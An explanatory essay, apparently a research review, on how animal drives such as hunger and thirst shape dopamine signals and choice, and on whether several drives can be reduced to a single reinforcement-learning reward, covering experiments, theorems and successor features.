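These dopamine neurons respond to the relief of a need, not to the need itself. Stimulating thirst neurons in mice that weren't thirsty made the mice drink eagerly. Without water, the stimulation had little effect on the dopamine neurons, but it strengthened their response when water arrived. Stimulating hunger neurons likewise strengthened the response to nutrients after absorption. We would expect both results if the brain weights each reward by the matching need. Injecting water also excited many of the dopamine neurons, while injecting strong salt solution inhibited them, which fits Keramati and Gutkin's idea that reward is movement towards a set point.

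The slow signals matter for learning. Mice came to prefer one fluid to another only because it rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. But the silencing wasn't limited to the neurons that respond to water, so the experiment doesn't show that those neurons alone produced the preference. A response that lasts half an hour is also hard to treat as an ordinary reward prediction error, which should last only a moment.

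### How hunger and thirst change the response to a cue

*Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that Millidge and colleagues later simulated. Eight rats worked for food pellets and sucrose solution, and before some sessions they filled up on one of the two. The cue for that reward then released less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than the other cue, and the difference was already present in the first fifth of the session. When the rats occasionally got the wrong reward, dopamine rose if it was the one they still wanted, but not if it was the one they had filled up on.

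The first trial is the best evidence on whether this change needs new learning, and its results were mixed. When the cue appeared, dopamine was lower than usual for both rewards. A drop specific to the unwanted reward appeared only after the lever came out, five seconds later (p = 0.012). The cue had already shown which reward was available, so the reward bases model predicts a specific drop at the cue too. The delay fits better with Byrnes's suggestion that a new need acts immediately only on what is about to happen. However, each rat had only one first trial per reward, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect at the cue.

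When the rats were hungry again in a later session, their dopamine response to the cue returned to normal immediately. A single cached value would have stayed low, because the rats had just spent a session learning that the reward was worth little. They must have kept the old value, either as a separate value for food or as a cached value used only when hungry.

*State-specific gating of salient cues by midbrain dopaminergic input to basal amygdala* (2019) studied the dopamine fibres that supply part of the amygdala in mice. After the mice had eaten, these fibres responded much less to cues for food, but as strongly as before or more strongly to cues for unavoidable punishment. Most of the fibres responded to both rewards and punishments, so they probably signal how important an event is rather than whether it is better than expected.

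Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, a preprint, compared cues for food and water in the same sessions. They taught 11 mice that one tone meant food at one port and another tone meant water at a second port. They then tested the mice after a night without either food or water. These are the average peak responses of dopamine neurons, in standard deviations above baseline:

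| State of the mice | Food cue | Water cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Thirsty | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Of 84 individual neurons in hungry mice, 72% responded to both cues, as did 62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one cue also tended to respond strongly to the other.

Mamaligas and colleagues then made well-fed mice hungry by stimulating neurons in the hypothalamus. The average response to the food cue rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water cue didn't change significantly. They argue that hunger probably acts before the signals reach the dopamine neurons, since making those neurons more excitable would increase their response to both cues.

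These results make it unlikely that most dopamine neurons respond to cues for only one kind of reward. They don't rule out mixtures, because a neuron whose signal is 80% about food and 20% about water would still respond to both cues. The correlation between the two responses suggests that the mixtures don't differ much between neurons, but it may also arise because some neurons respond more to any tone that starts a trial.

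### Separate values, one error

A compromise would fit much of this evidence. The brain could keep separate values, as in reward bases, but add up the errors, weighted by need, before they reach the dopamine neurons:

$$\delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose the food cue and the water cue each predict one unit of reward, and a hungry mouse weights food at 8 and water at 4. Every dopamine neuron could signal an error of 8 for the food cue and 4 for the water cue, and thirst would reverse the numbers. This is close to what Mamaligas and colleagues found. It doesn't require specialised dopamine neurons, but there must be some other way to decide which stored value an error should change, such as PVLV's rule that only the active outcome's units can learn.

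If the summed error also trains a cached value for each action, that value combines food and water and doesn't change when the animal's needs do. A cue could then become attractive at once while an action kept its old value. This roughly matches the difference between Robinson and Berridge's results with a salt lever and Balleine's with a food lever. But neither this compromise nor reward bases can explain why eating the food away from the lever helped Balleine's rats to adjust.

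### What would decide between the accounts?

Researchers would need to follow the same neurons as an animal's needs change. Mamaligas and colleagues couldn't do this, because their view of the brain shifted slightly from day to day. The experiment should use several sights and sounds for each reward, so that a neuron's preference for a particular tone isn't mistaken for a preference for food. The animal should learn the cues only while both hungry and thirsty, so that it can't have stored a separate value for when it is full. The researchers should then feed it away from the cues and record its response before it gets any reward in the task.

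| Account | Food and water cues of equal value | Food cue after a meal | Food replaces water of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cached value, one error | Same response in each neuron | No change | No error |
| Separate values, one error | Same response in each neuron | Response falls in all neurons | No error |
| Separate errors | Some neurons favour food, others water | Response falls, mostly in neurons that favour food | Some neurons fire more, others less |
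| One error divided by sensory features | Neurons favour particular sights or sounds | No change | No total error |

The test in the last column needs recordings from individual neurons because, if some neurons fired more and others less, the changes could cancel out in a measurement of total dopamine. Papageorgiou and colleagues sometimes swapped the rewards while the rats wanted both about equally, but their electrodes measured dopamine from many neurons at once and could have missed such opposite changes.

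## What happens when drives conflict?

An animal can usually do only one thing at a time, whether its brain stores one value for each option or several. The rat with two levers chose easily after its meal because it no longer wanted food. Choosing is harder when two needs are about equally strong, or when the food is next to a predator.

### Three ways to choose

The rule in the two-lever example was to multiply each outcome by its drive weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. Another rule would put the strongest drive in control and ignore the others. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter needs an option that partly serves both needs. Suppose a rat has a weight of 10 for food and 8 for water, and can choose one unit of dry food, one unit of water, or a juicy fruit that provides 0.7 units of each. If the rat adds the weighted values, the fruit is worth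 12.6, more than the food (10) or the water (8), so the rat eats the fruit. If hunger alone is in control, the dry food is worth 10 and the fruit only 7, so the rat eats the dry food.

When only food and water are on offer, the two rules agree on each choice, and the rat's behavior depends on how long a drive stays in control. Suppose hunger and thirst both start at 10, and each mouthful of food or water lowers the matching need by 1. The first choice is a tie, so suppose the rat eats. If it chooses again after every mouthful, it drinks next, because its hunger has fallen to 9. The needs are then equal again, so it never takes more than two mouthfuls of the same thing in a row. But if the winning drive stays in control until it is satisfied, the rat takes ten mouthfuls of food and then ten of water.

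A third possibility is that persistent brain activity keeps the animal pursuing one goal until it is full or a random fluctuation lets it switch. In that case, the rat would eat for a while, then abruptly start drinking with no obvious trigger.

| Rule | Choices when hunger and thirst start equal | Effect of briefly boosting thirst while the animal is eating |
|---|---|---|
| Add weighted values and take the best | Frequent, regular switches | Drinks whenever thirst exceeds hunger, then goes back to food |
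| Strongest drive stays in control until satisfied | One long run of each | None |
| Persistent activity holds one goal | Runs of varying length | Sometimes switches, and may keep drinking afterwards |

### Runs of food and runs of water

Philosophers have long asked what an equally hungry and thirsty donkey would do halfway between food and water, a puzzle known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave 15 mice a similar choice in 22 sessions. They held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food, salted so that it would relieve less thirst. When a certain smell appeared, the first spout the mouse licked delivered a drop. The mice made hundreds of choices before they had eaten and drunk enough.

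The spouts were equally close to the mouth, so switching took almost no effort. Yet the mice made long runs of the same choice, then switched suddenly. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. A 90% chance of repeating gives runs averaging ten choices, compared with two for a mouse choosing between the spouts at random. A thirstier mouse was more likely to choose water, but its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Freely moving mice that had to cross a box to collect each drop also chose in runs.

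The researchers then stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice switched to water only some of the time, but when they did, they often kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation stopped.

To explain this, Richman and colleagues borrowed an equation that physicists use for a particle jostled by molecules. In simplified form,

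$$dx = -a\,\nabla U(x)\,dt + b\,dW$$

Here x is the state of the brain, U is a landscape with one dip for food and another for water, and dW is random noise. The numbers a and b set how strongly the slope and the noise move the state. The state moves much like a ball in a shaken tray. Hunger deepens the food dip and thirst deepens the water dip, and what the mouse does depends on which dip the ball is in when the smell arrives. As the mouse eats, the food dip gets shallower, so the ball escapes more easily. A mouse that is equally hungry and thirsty can still act, because the ball is nearly always in one dip or the other, and the noise soon pushes it off the ridge between them.

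The ball also keeps moving while the mouse waits, so the model predicts more switches after longer gaps between choices. The mice showed this pattern, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.41).

Recordings from seven mice provided a harder test. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the smell appeared, when the mouse couldn't know a choice was coming. These neurons were spread over many brain areas. Just before a switch, their combined activity predicted the mouse's next choice less accurately, as we would expect if the state were near the ridge.

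The results rule out the simplest forms of the first two rules, but the brain could still compare values. A mouse that added up weighted values, gave a bonus to whatever it chose last, and made some random errors would also choose in irregular runs. Richman and colleagues fitted the model's three free parameters to the mice's choices, so its match to the run lengths is weaker evidence than the neural activity before a switch. They also measured thirst by counting how many drops of water a mouse went on to take before it stopped, so "equally hungry and thirsty" describes the mouse's later behaviour rather than the state of its blood.

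Food always came from the right-hand spout, so the activity of some "goal" neurons may have reflected the mouse preparing to lick to the right. Two findings suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The neurons' activity predicted the mouse's choices better than its small movements did, and stimulating thirst neurons moved brain activity towards the water pattern even when no spouts were in reach.

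Other experiments suggest that a goal can outlast the signal that started it. Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons, go quiet within seconds of an animal finding food, so it is puzzling that they cause eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), Chen, Lin and colleagues briefly stimulated these neurons before food was available. The mice later ate eagerly for tens of minutes, although the stimulation had ended.

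### Hunger against pain and fear

Nicholas Betley, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in The Transmitter that Richman's model leaves out immediate threats and pain. His laboratory had studied how hunger affects pain. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) injected 2% formalin into the paws of six fed mice and six food-deprived mice. Formalin hurts at once, then causes a second, longer period of pain as the paw becomes inflamed. The hungry mice reacted as much as the fed mice at first, but much less during the inflammation.

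Activating hunger neurons in fed mice also suppressed inflammatory pain. Only the neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, had this effect, and they number about 300, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

None of the three rules predicts this, because they all describe how an animal chooses between options, and these mice were only reacting to a sore paw. Hunger seems to have reduced the pain itself. Keramati and Gutkin's distance-based reward comes closer, because a large food deficit makes relieving any other deficit less rewarding, but that would apply equally to both kinds of pain. The difference between them makes sense if immediate pain means that something is damaging the body now, whereas lasting pain mainly encourages an animal to rest while it heals. A starving mouse can delay resting, but it still needs to get away from whatever is injuring it.

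Penn Today reports that Nitsan Goldstein, then a student in Betley's laboratory, found that thirst and fear, like hunger, can reduce lasting pain. *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior* (Goldstein, Maes and colleagues, 2024) links the effect to the same brainstem relay. If several urgent needs can act on pain in one place, the brain may not need a separate arrangement for every pair of needs.

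Hunger can also override fear. In *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) found in behavioural tests that activity in hunger neurons could suppress thirst, anxiety, innate fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mouse could get at food. This fits a comparison of options better than the pain results do, since a hungry mouse gains nothing by being brave if it can't reach food. The effect of hunger also seems graded. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* compares five levels of appetite and reports that hungrier mice spent less time on social behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking of needs.

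*Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that a predator's presence made hunger neurons less active and led mice to seek less food, but a greater need for calories partly restored food-seeking. Pain can also suppress feeding. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated a group of pain-sensitive neurons in mice, and the mice then ate less often and worked less for food.

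Timing may matter as well as strength. In *Pre-emptive stimulation of AgRP neurons in fed mice enables conditioned food seeking under threat* (Jikomes, Ramesh and colleagues, 2016), stimulating hunger neurons made fed mice seek food in a threatening arena only if the stimulation began before they entered. If the brain only compared the current strengths of hunger and fear, the order shouldn't matter. A brain already in a state of avoiding danger might be hard to shift out of it, as in Richman's model. But the effects of stimulation may also just need time to build up, and Chen's results show that they fade slowly.

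### Is safety a drive?

*A lateral hypothalamic neuronal population expressing leptin receptors counteracts anxiety to enable adaptive behavioral responses* (2025) describes anxiety as fulfilling a "need for safety" that competes with needs such as eating. Safety resembles a drive in that it competes with hunger, its influence depends on the state of the body, and an animal will work for it. But hunger is a deficit inside the body that grows with time and that a meal fills. A mouse can't store safety in this way, because an hour in its burrow doesn't make it any less vulnerable when it next meets a cat. Its need for safety depends mostly on where the cat is.

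A theorist could still give danger a set point of zero and reward the mouse for moving closer to that set point, but would also have to penalize the mouse for moving away from it. An agent that got a reward of 1 for escaping a cat, and no penalty for approaching one, could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly approaching the cat and running away. If approaching carries a penalty of 1 and escaping one step later earns 1, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the round trip worth −0.1, so the agent has no reason to try it.

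Learning is also different, because a rat that keeps finding food confirms that the food is there, but a rat that keeps avoiding a shock gets no more evidence of the shock. Suppose a tone predicts a shock worth −10, and a rat learns to leave when it hears the tone. The first time it leaves, nothing happens, so the reward prediction error is 0 − (−10) = 10, and the rat can learn from relief much as it could from food. But each safe trial also raises the tone's value. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value is −8 after one trial and about −1.1 after ten, even if the shock is as dangerous as ever.

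The rat could get around this by storing separate values for staying and leaving. It never stays, so the value of staying remains at −10 and the rat keeps avoiding the shock. But it would never find out if the experimenter switched the shock off. An animal can learn about food from a few wasted trips, but it may not survive its first mistake with a predator, so it makes sense for fear to fade slowly, or for some of it to be innate.

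### One learner for each need

If needs conflict so often, an agent might do better to learn about each one separately. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated agents that had to find the right resources to keep several bodily variables near their set points. One kind of agent learned from a combined reward and the other had a separate learner for each need, as in an earlier study from the same group, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. The second kind added up its learners' values for each possible move and chose the move with the highest total, which is the first of the three rules. The study mainly measured how well the agents kept their variables in balance.

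The agents with several learners did better in three ways. They explored without the designers making them move at random, they coped better when the environment changed, and they kept their needs in balance better as the number of needs grew. The earlier study also found that such agents needed very little imposed exploration.

Conflict between drives might lead an agent to explore. Suppose an agent has found food but not water. A single learner's best known move is towards the food, and it may keep returning there unless something forces it to look elsewhere. With separate learners, once the agent has eaten enough, the food learner no longer favours going back. The water learner's values then decide where the agent goes, and because those values are still mostly guesses, the agent tries new places. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the other advantages partly to this exploration and partly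 to each learner having something simpler to represent.

If the combined reward is just the sum of the separate rewards, both kinds of agent have the same goal, and any advantage comes from how they learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent with many drives can have a goal that an agent with a single reward can't. A single-reward agent that explored better might also close much of the performance gap.

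Separate learners can also overestimate what an option is worth, in a way that a single learner doesn't, if each one's values are calculated as if it will control every later move. Suppose a room contains food worth 10 and water worth 10, but the agent can take only one before the door closes. The food learner values the room at 10 as if the agent will take the food, and the water learner values it at 10 as if the agent will take the water. These values add up to 20, so the agent chooses the room over a fruit worth 15 and gets only 10. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that agents can avoid this if each learner bases its values on what the whole agent actually does, but those values then depend on the compromises the agent was making while the learners were being trained.

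The simulated worlds were also small and simple, and their designers chose the needs in advance and gave each one its own learner. An animal's needs overlap more, since one drink can contain water, sugar and salt. The task also dealt with deficits that the agent could fill. A learner for safety would be harder to add, because it would have to learn from harms that the other learners' choices exposed the agent to, and a fatal one would end the learning.

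## Is a set of drives just scalar reward with a hidden state?

A rat may prefer food to water before a meal and water to food after it. A single reward can explain this switch, because the standard theory has always let reward depend on the agent's state. If that state includes the rat's body, the reward for the same pellet can be 10 when the rat's stomach is empty and 0 when it is full. A set of drives might then be just one reward that depends on a few bodily variables an observer can't see.

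### The case for a single reward

Let s be the situation outside the body and h the internal state, such as the levels of hunger and thirst. An action a produces an amount o<sub>i</sub> of each kind of outcome and changes the internal state to h′. The reward is the weighted sum of the outcomes:

$$r(s,h,a) = \sum_i w_i(h)\,o_i(s,a)$$

This is a single number. If we treat s and h together as the state, the result is an ordinary decision problem, as long as what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. When there is no chance involved, the value Q of an action under the best policy follows the usual rule:

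$$Q(s,h,a) = r(s,h,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',h',a')$$

For the two levers, where the trial ends after one press, this gives:

| Internal state | Left lever (food) | Right lever (water) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 10 | 6 | Left |
| Full and thirsty | 0 | 6 | Right |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 10 | 0 | Left |

An agent that knows these values switches to water straight after its meal, just as the vector learner does. The argument also holds without a weighted sum, because Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the reduction in distance from the set point, is a single number that depends on the internal state.

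It doesn't even need a list of drives. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent whose preferences about whole histories, meaning everything it has observed and done, can be summarised by a utility u. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r = u(\text{history with this step}) - u(\text{history before it})$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one may depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to work it out. An animal's body makes this easier. A rat doesn't have to remember every pellet it has eaten, because it can get most of the information it needs from how full its stomach is.

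### What the learner still has to do

The argument shows that a suitable reward exists, but an animal also has to learn how to get it. To do that, it has to sense h, even if the experimenter can't. Suppose a rat is always thirsty but hungry on only half its trials. Water is always worth 6, while food is worth 10 when the rat is hungry and 0 when it is full. If the rat can't sense its hunger, food is worth 5 on average, so its best policy is always to press the water lever, which earns 6. If it can, it presses for food when hungry and for water when full, earning an average of 8.

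The rat also has to learn what each action is worth at each level of need. The room of 36 squares had 3,600 combinations with hunger and thirst alone, and would have 3.6 million with five needs. Treating similar levels alike would reduce that number, but the rat may still lack some of the experience it needs. A rat that has just drunk its fill gets a reward of 0 from a pool, the same as from dry ground. If it learns only from reward, the visit teaches it nothing that will help when it is thirsty, whereas a rat that records outcomes separately learns that the pool has water.

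Levels of need that the animal has never experienced are an even harder problem. Extrapolating from past experience would have kept Robinson and Berridge's rats away from the salt lever. The formal argument takes the weights w(h) as given and doesn't explain how an animal could have them for states it has never been in.

### When needs change during the plan

A vector learner avoids most of this learning by multiplying its stored outcomes by its current weights. That gives the right answer only if the weights stay the same until the outcomes arrive.

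Suppose a rat has a weight of 10 for food and 6 for water, and eating one pellet lowers the food weight to 3. It can enter a room with two pellets or a room with one pellet followed by a sip of water, and the door closes behind it. Ignoring discounting:

| Room | Value using today's weights | Reward the rat would get |
|---|---|---|
| Two pellets | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| A pellet, then water | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

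Using today's weights, the rat chooses the two pellets and gets 3 less than it could have.

Waiting causes the same problem. A rat that has just drunk might have a weight of 4 for food and 1 for water. It must choose between a long tunnel to food and an equally long tunnel to water, and by the time it reaches the end of either, the weights will be 5 for food and 8 for water. The current weights favour food, but water will be worth more when the rat arrives.

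An agent that has learned values for each combination of s and h makes neither mistake, because its values account for how h will change. Updating the weights at every step helps a vector learner only while it can still turn back. So the vector learner is a shortcut, and it can do worse than an agent that has fully solved the single-reward problem.

### Averaging before or after scoring

There is one kind of preference that no single reward can reproduce, however much the state includes. Suppose a day's value to an animal is the amount of food or water it gets, whichever is less. Policy A yields 10 units of either food or water, with equal chance, and none of the other. Policy B always yields 4 units of each.

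| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each possible day, then average the scores | Average of 0 and 0 = 0 | 4 | B |
| Average the amounts, then score the result | Smaller of 5 and 5 = 5 | 4 | A |

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends scoring outcomes before averaging them when the result of each episode matters, and averaging first when only the average over many episodes matters.

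Scoring first is compatible with a single reward. The agent can get a reward whenever the smaller of its two totals rises. If it collects 4 units of food and then 4 of water, the food brings no reward and each unit of water brings a reward of 1. The agent has to track what it has already collected, because the same water would bring no reward on a day without food. Vamplew and colleagues suggest adding a record of past rewards to the state for this reason.

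No single reward is compatible with averaging first. Suppose a reward totals a for the day with only food, b for the day with only water and c for the balanced day. Under the rule, a guaranteed day with only food scores 0, as does a guaranteed day with only water, and the balanced day scores 4, so a and b must both be less than c. Policy A's expected reward, (a + b)/2, is therefore also less than c. But the rule ranks A above the balanced day, so no values of a, b and c can work.

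A hidden state doesn't help, because a, b and c could already depend on everything that happened that day, inside or outside the body. The reward would have to depend on the odds of things that didn't happen, so that a day without water counted for more if there had been a good chance of water.

### Could an animal average first?

The rule makes an odd but testable prediction. If the only options are a day with just food and a day with just water, an agent that averages first would rather toss a coin between them than choose either, because the toss scores 5 and either day on its own scores 0. An agent that maximises expected reward gains nothing from the toss, since an average can't be higher than the better of the two options. The test would have to look at single choices, because an animal that switches between food and water over several trials may just be responding to its changing needs.

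Choosing policy A over B wouldn't prove that an animal averages first. If its body could store any surplus, only the total amounts of food and water over a longer period would matter. Over two days, policy A would score an average of 2.5 a day, still less than B's 4. But over 16 days or more, luck would even out enough for A to score slightly more than 4. Preferring A would then make sense under the ordinary rule, with the whole period scored at once. Ants that share what they collect could also do well if half brought back food and half brought back water, because the colony would actually have both.

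Averaging first seems a poor rule for a single animal. An animal can store energy as fat but has no comparable store of water, and it can't survive on water it might have had.

### What the theorems require

Bowling and colleagues set out five conditions on an agent's preferences between histories, including gambles over them.

| Condition | What it requires | How an animal might break it |
|---|---|---|
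| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent | It can't compare food with safety at all |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go in circles | It prefers food to water, water to salt and salt to food |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | It averages amounts before scoring them |
| Continuity | If B is between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | It won't accept any risk of death for any amount of food |
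| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 | It prefers food to water, but a meal reverses this |

They prove that a reward based only on the latest experience, with a discount that may vary with that experience, can reproduce preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough.

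Drives can satisfy the last condition, despite seeming to break it, if the description of each experience includes the internal state. Eating while hungry and eating while full then count as different experiences, so a preference that changes after a meal isn't necessarily a reversal between the same two things.

An example that Bowling and colleagues take from David Abel and others shows why the extra state matters. In a food-and-water version, a rat passes two stations and should eat at one and drink at the other, in either order. Fixed rewards for eating and drinking at each station can't make both of these plans better than eating twice or drinking twice. The two good plans have the same total reward as the two bad ones, because each pair includes every action once. A single reward can favour both good plans if it depends on the rat's hunger and thirst, and these depend at the second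 station on what the rat did at the first.

Even with memory in its state, a single reward can produce the right action without ranking all policies correctly. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, with a heavy penalty for variance in the total. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, and a single reward can produce this if the state includes the first result. But a variance penalty can violate independence. If a policy's value is its mean minus four times its variance, a certain 0 is worth 0, a certain 1 is worth 1 and an even chance of either is worth −0.5. Expected reward would put the gamble between the two certain results, so it can't reproduce this ranking.

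A limit on one kind of outcome causes a similar problem. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of a second at 0 or above. Option A gives averages of 0.5 and 0, and option B gives 1 and −1, so only A is allowed. Now suppose that whichever option the agent picks, it has a 50% chance of getting a third option instead, which gives 0 and 1. The averages become 0.25 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5 and 0 for B. Both are now allowed, and the agent prefers B because it gives more of the first reward. An animal that sought as much food as possible while keeping its average level of danger below a limit could reverse its preference in the same way.

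In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity condition. Building on Hausner's 1954 theorem, they show that preferences meeting the first three conditions always correspond to a list of rewards in strict order of priority. The agent compares two options by their first entries and looks at the second entries only if the first are equal. If one outcome is infinitely bad, two entries are enough, one for the chance of avoiding it and one for ordinary reward. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but goes for the reward when both routes are equally safe. For sequences of events, the result also requires that past events don't change preferences about the future.

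This leaves few options between a single reward and strict priorities. If an animal's preferences meet the first three conditions and it trades its needs off smoothly, a single reward that can depend on the animal's history is enough to represent them. Hungry mice take more risks for food, which looks more like a trade-off than a strict priority for safety. Survival could instead be the first priority, since starving is also dangerous, but then the other needs would matter only when two plans gave exactly the same chance of survival.

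*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that one reward can replace several only if the task amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. The proof assumes that the new task has no extra states, which rules out adding hunger or a running total. It also requires the single reward to rank every policy correctly, because real learners often don't find the best one. If matching the best policy were enough, one reward could express any task whose solution is a fixed action in each state. The theorem is consistent with the case for a single reward, because that case depends on adding states.

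They also consider aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new reward can in general make an agent that maximises its average total averse to risk in this way. They allow for exceptions where each state can be reached by only one route, so the state reveals the history, but they object that designing a reward for such a case takes detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection seems weaker for animals, whose bodies keep a partial record of what they have eaten and drunk wherever they are. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, that record lets a single reward make the rat averse to risk.

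Their last type of task concerns what an agent could do. For example, a mouse might feed only where it could still get back to its burrow. An ordinary reward could penalise the cut-off places in any particular field, but it would need changing if the burrow moved.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop paper on the same three types of task, claimed to disprove Sutton's hypothesis. That seems too strong, because the hypothesis doesn't require the state to stay fixed, and adding to the state resolves some of the examples. Adding to the state doesn't resolve the examples that involve averaging first, so the hypothesis does fail if averaging first counts as a legitimate goal.

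### Is one reward enough for intelligence?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made the broader claim in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could account for intelligence and abilities such as perception and learning. They took reward to be a single number, which they said could represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

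Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. If the options are 10 units of food, 10 units of water or 4 of each, no positive weights make the balanced option best. Even with equal weights of 0.5, the options score 5, 5 and 4. But a single reward for raising the smaller of the two totals favours the balanced option, so the objection applies to weighted sums and not to single rewards in general.

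They also argue that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one entry. This is true, but a vector alone doesn't determine whether an agent should prefer more food or more water. The agent also needs a rule for comparing vectors, and if that rule scores each history and averages the scores, the agent is again maximising a single reward.

The paper's argument about changing goals is stronger. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) says that a single reward fixes one weighting of the objectives. That isn't true if hunger is part of the state, but the paper is right that an agent can adapt faster if it has learned about outcomes it doesn't currently want. For example, the rat that passes a pool just after drinking can learn where the water is before it is thirsty again. A planner that remembers where the pool is could also adapt quickly with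 a single reward, so the advantage is over agents that learn only from the reward they receive.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, arguing that even if the brain puts different needs on a common scale, their relative weights change with the state of the body. Silver's side could accept this, since a scalar reward can use weights that depend on the internal state.

One argument is that pain and hunger can't share a reward because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. Different discount rates do cause a problem. Suppose relief from pain is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.5, and food is worth 8 with a factor of 0.9. If both are available now, relief is better. If both are one step away, relief is worth 5 and food is worth 7.2, so an agent planning ahead chooses food and then changes its mind when the time comes. A single reward with a discount factor of 0.9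 can represent the original plan if the state includes a clock and the reward for relief after t steps is multiplied by (5/9)<sup>t</sup>. But the agent would have to remember when it made the plan and stick to it.

The two sides agree more about what is possible in principle. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge and imitation, and that an agent maximising one might develop several internal rewards, much as evolution produced animals with many drives. But they think it is more practical to build in several rewards from the start, partly for safety reasons.

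Other critics disagree with both sides. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximisation can't explain many of the abilities on Silver's list, which is a different objection from calling for more than one reward.

An essay with the same title, *Reward Is Not Enough*, considers a bird that has to learn to sing. The bird could learn from a reward for singing well, but it also has to decide how long to practise and how long to forage. A wrong note should discourage the movement that produced it without discouraging practice, so learning to sing and learning how to divide its time may need different signals. Both signals could still serve a single goal, such as leaving more offspring.

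## Can artificial agents revalue outcomes at once?

A reward that depends on hunger can describe a rat's switch from food to water after a meal, but it doesn't give the rat a quick way to learn that switch. AI researchers have worked on much the same problem since the 1990s, usually without thinking about bodies. They wanted an agent trained on one task to do well at another in the same surroundings when only the rewards had changed. Their main solution is to store predictions of what will happen separately from how much each outcome is worth.

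### Predicting places, then features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two places as similar if they tend to lead to the same places. In his successor representation, the agent stores, for each state s, how often it expects to be in every state s′ from then on, and it discounts later visits just as it would discount later rewards. If M(s, s′) is this prediction and r(s′) is the reward in each state, then

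$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

If the reward in one place changes, the agent replaces one number in r, and the value of every state that leads there changes immediately. The drawback is that M needs an entry for every pair of states, so it had 1,296 entries for the 36-square room that Millidge and colleagues simulated.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with a shorter list of features. A feature φ<sub>i</sub> can be anything measurable about a step, such as whether the agent got a pellet or a sip of water. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = Σ w<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>, and give hunger and thirst as an example of why the weights might change. For each action, the agent stores the discounted total of each feature that it expects if it takes that action and then follows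 its policy π:

$$\psi_i^{\pi}(s,a) = E\big[\phi_{i,1} + \gamma\,\phi_{i,2} + \gamma^2\phi_{i,3} + \dots\big]$$

These totals are the successor features. Since the weights are the same at every step, the agent can add up each feature over time first and multiply by the weights afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

To learn the totals, it uses the ordinary temporal-difference rule, with a separate error for each feature:

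$$\delta_i = \phi_i + \gamma\,\psi_i(s',a') - \psi_i(s,a)$$

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state. If the features are the types of reward, the algebra is the same as in the reward bases model. But features can also include things that have never been rewarding, such as a colour or a sound.

In principle, the method can represent any reward, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But an agent whose only feature was its reward would again have just a single cached value, so the method is useful only if the features already separate the things whose worth will change.

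### Water beyond the second fork

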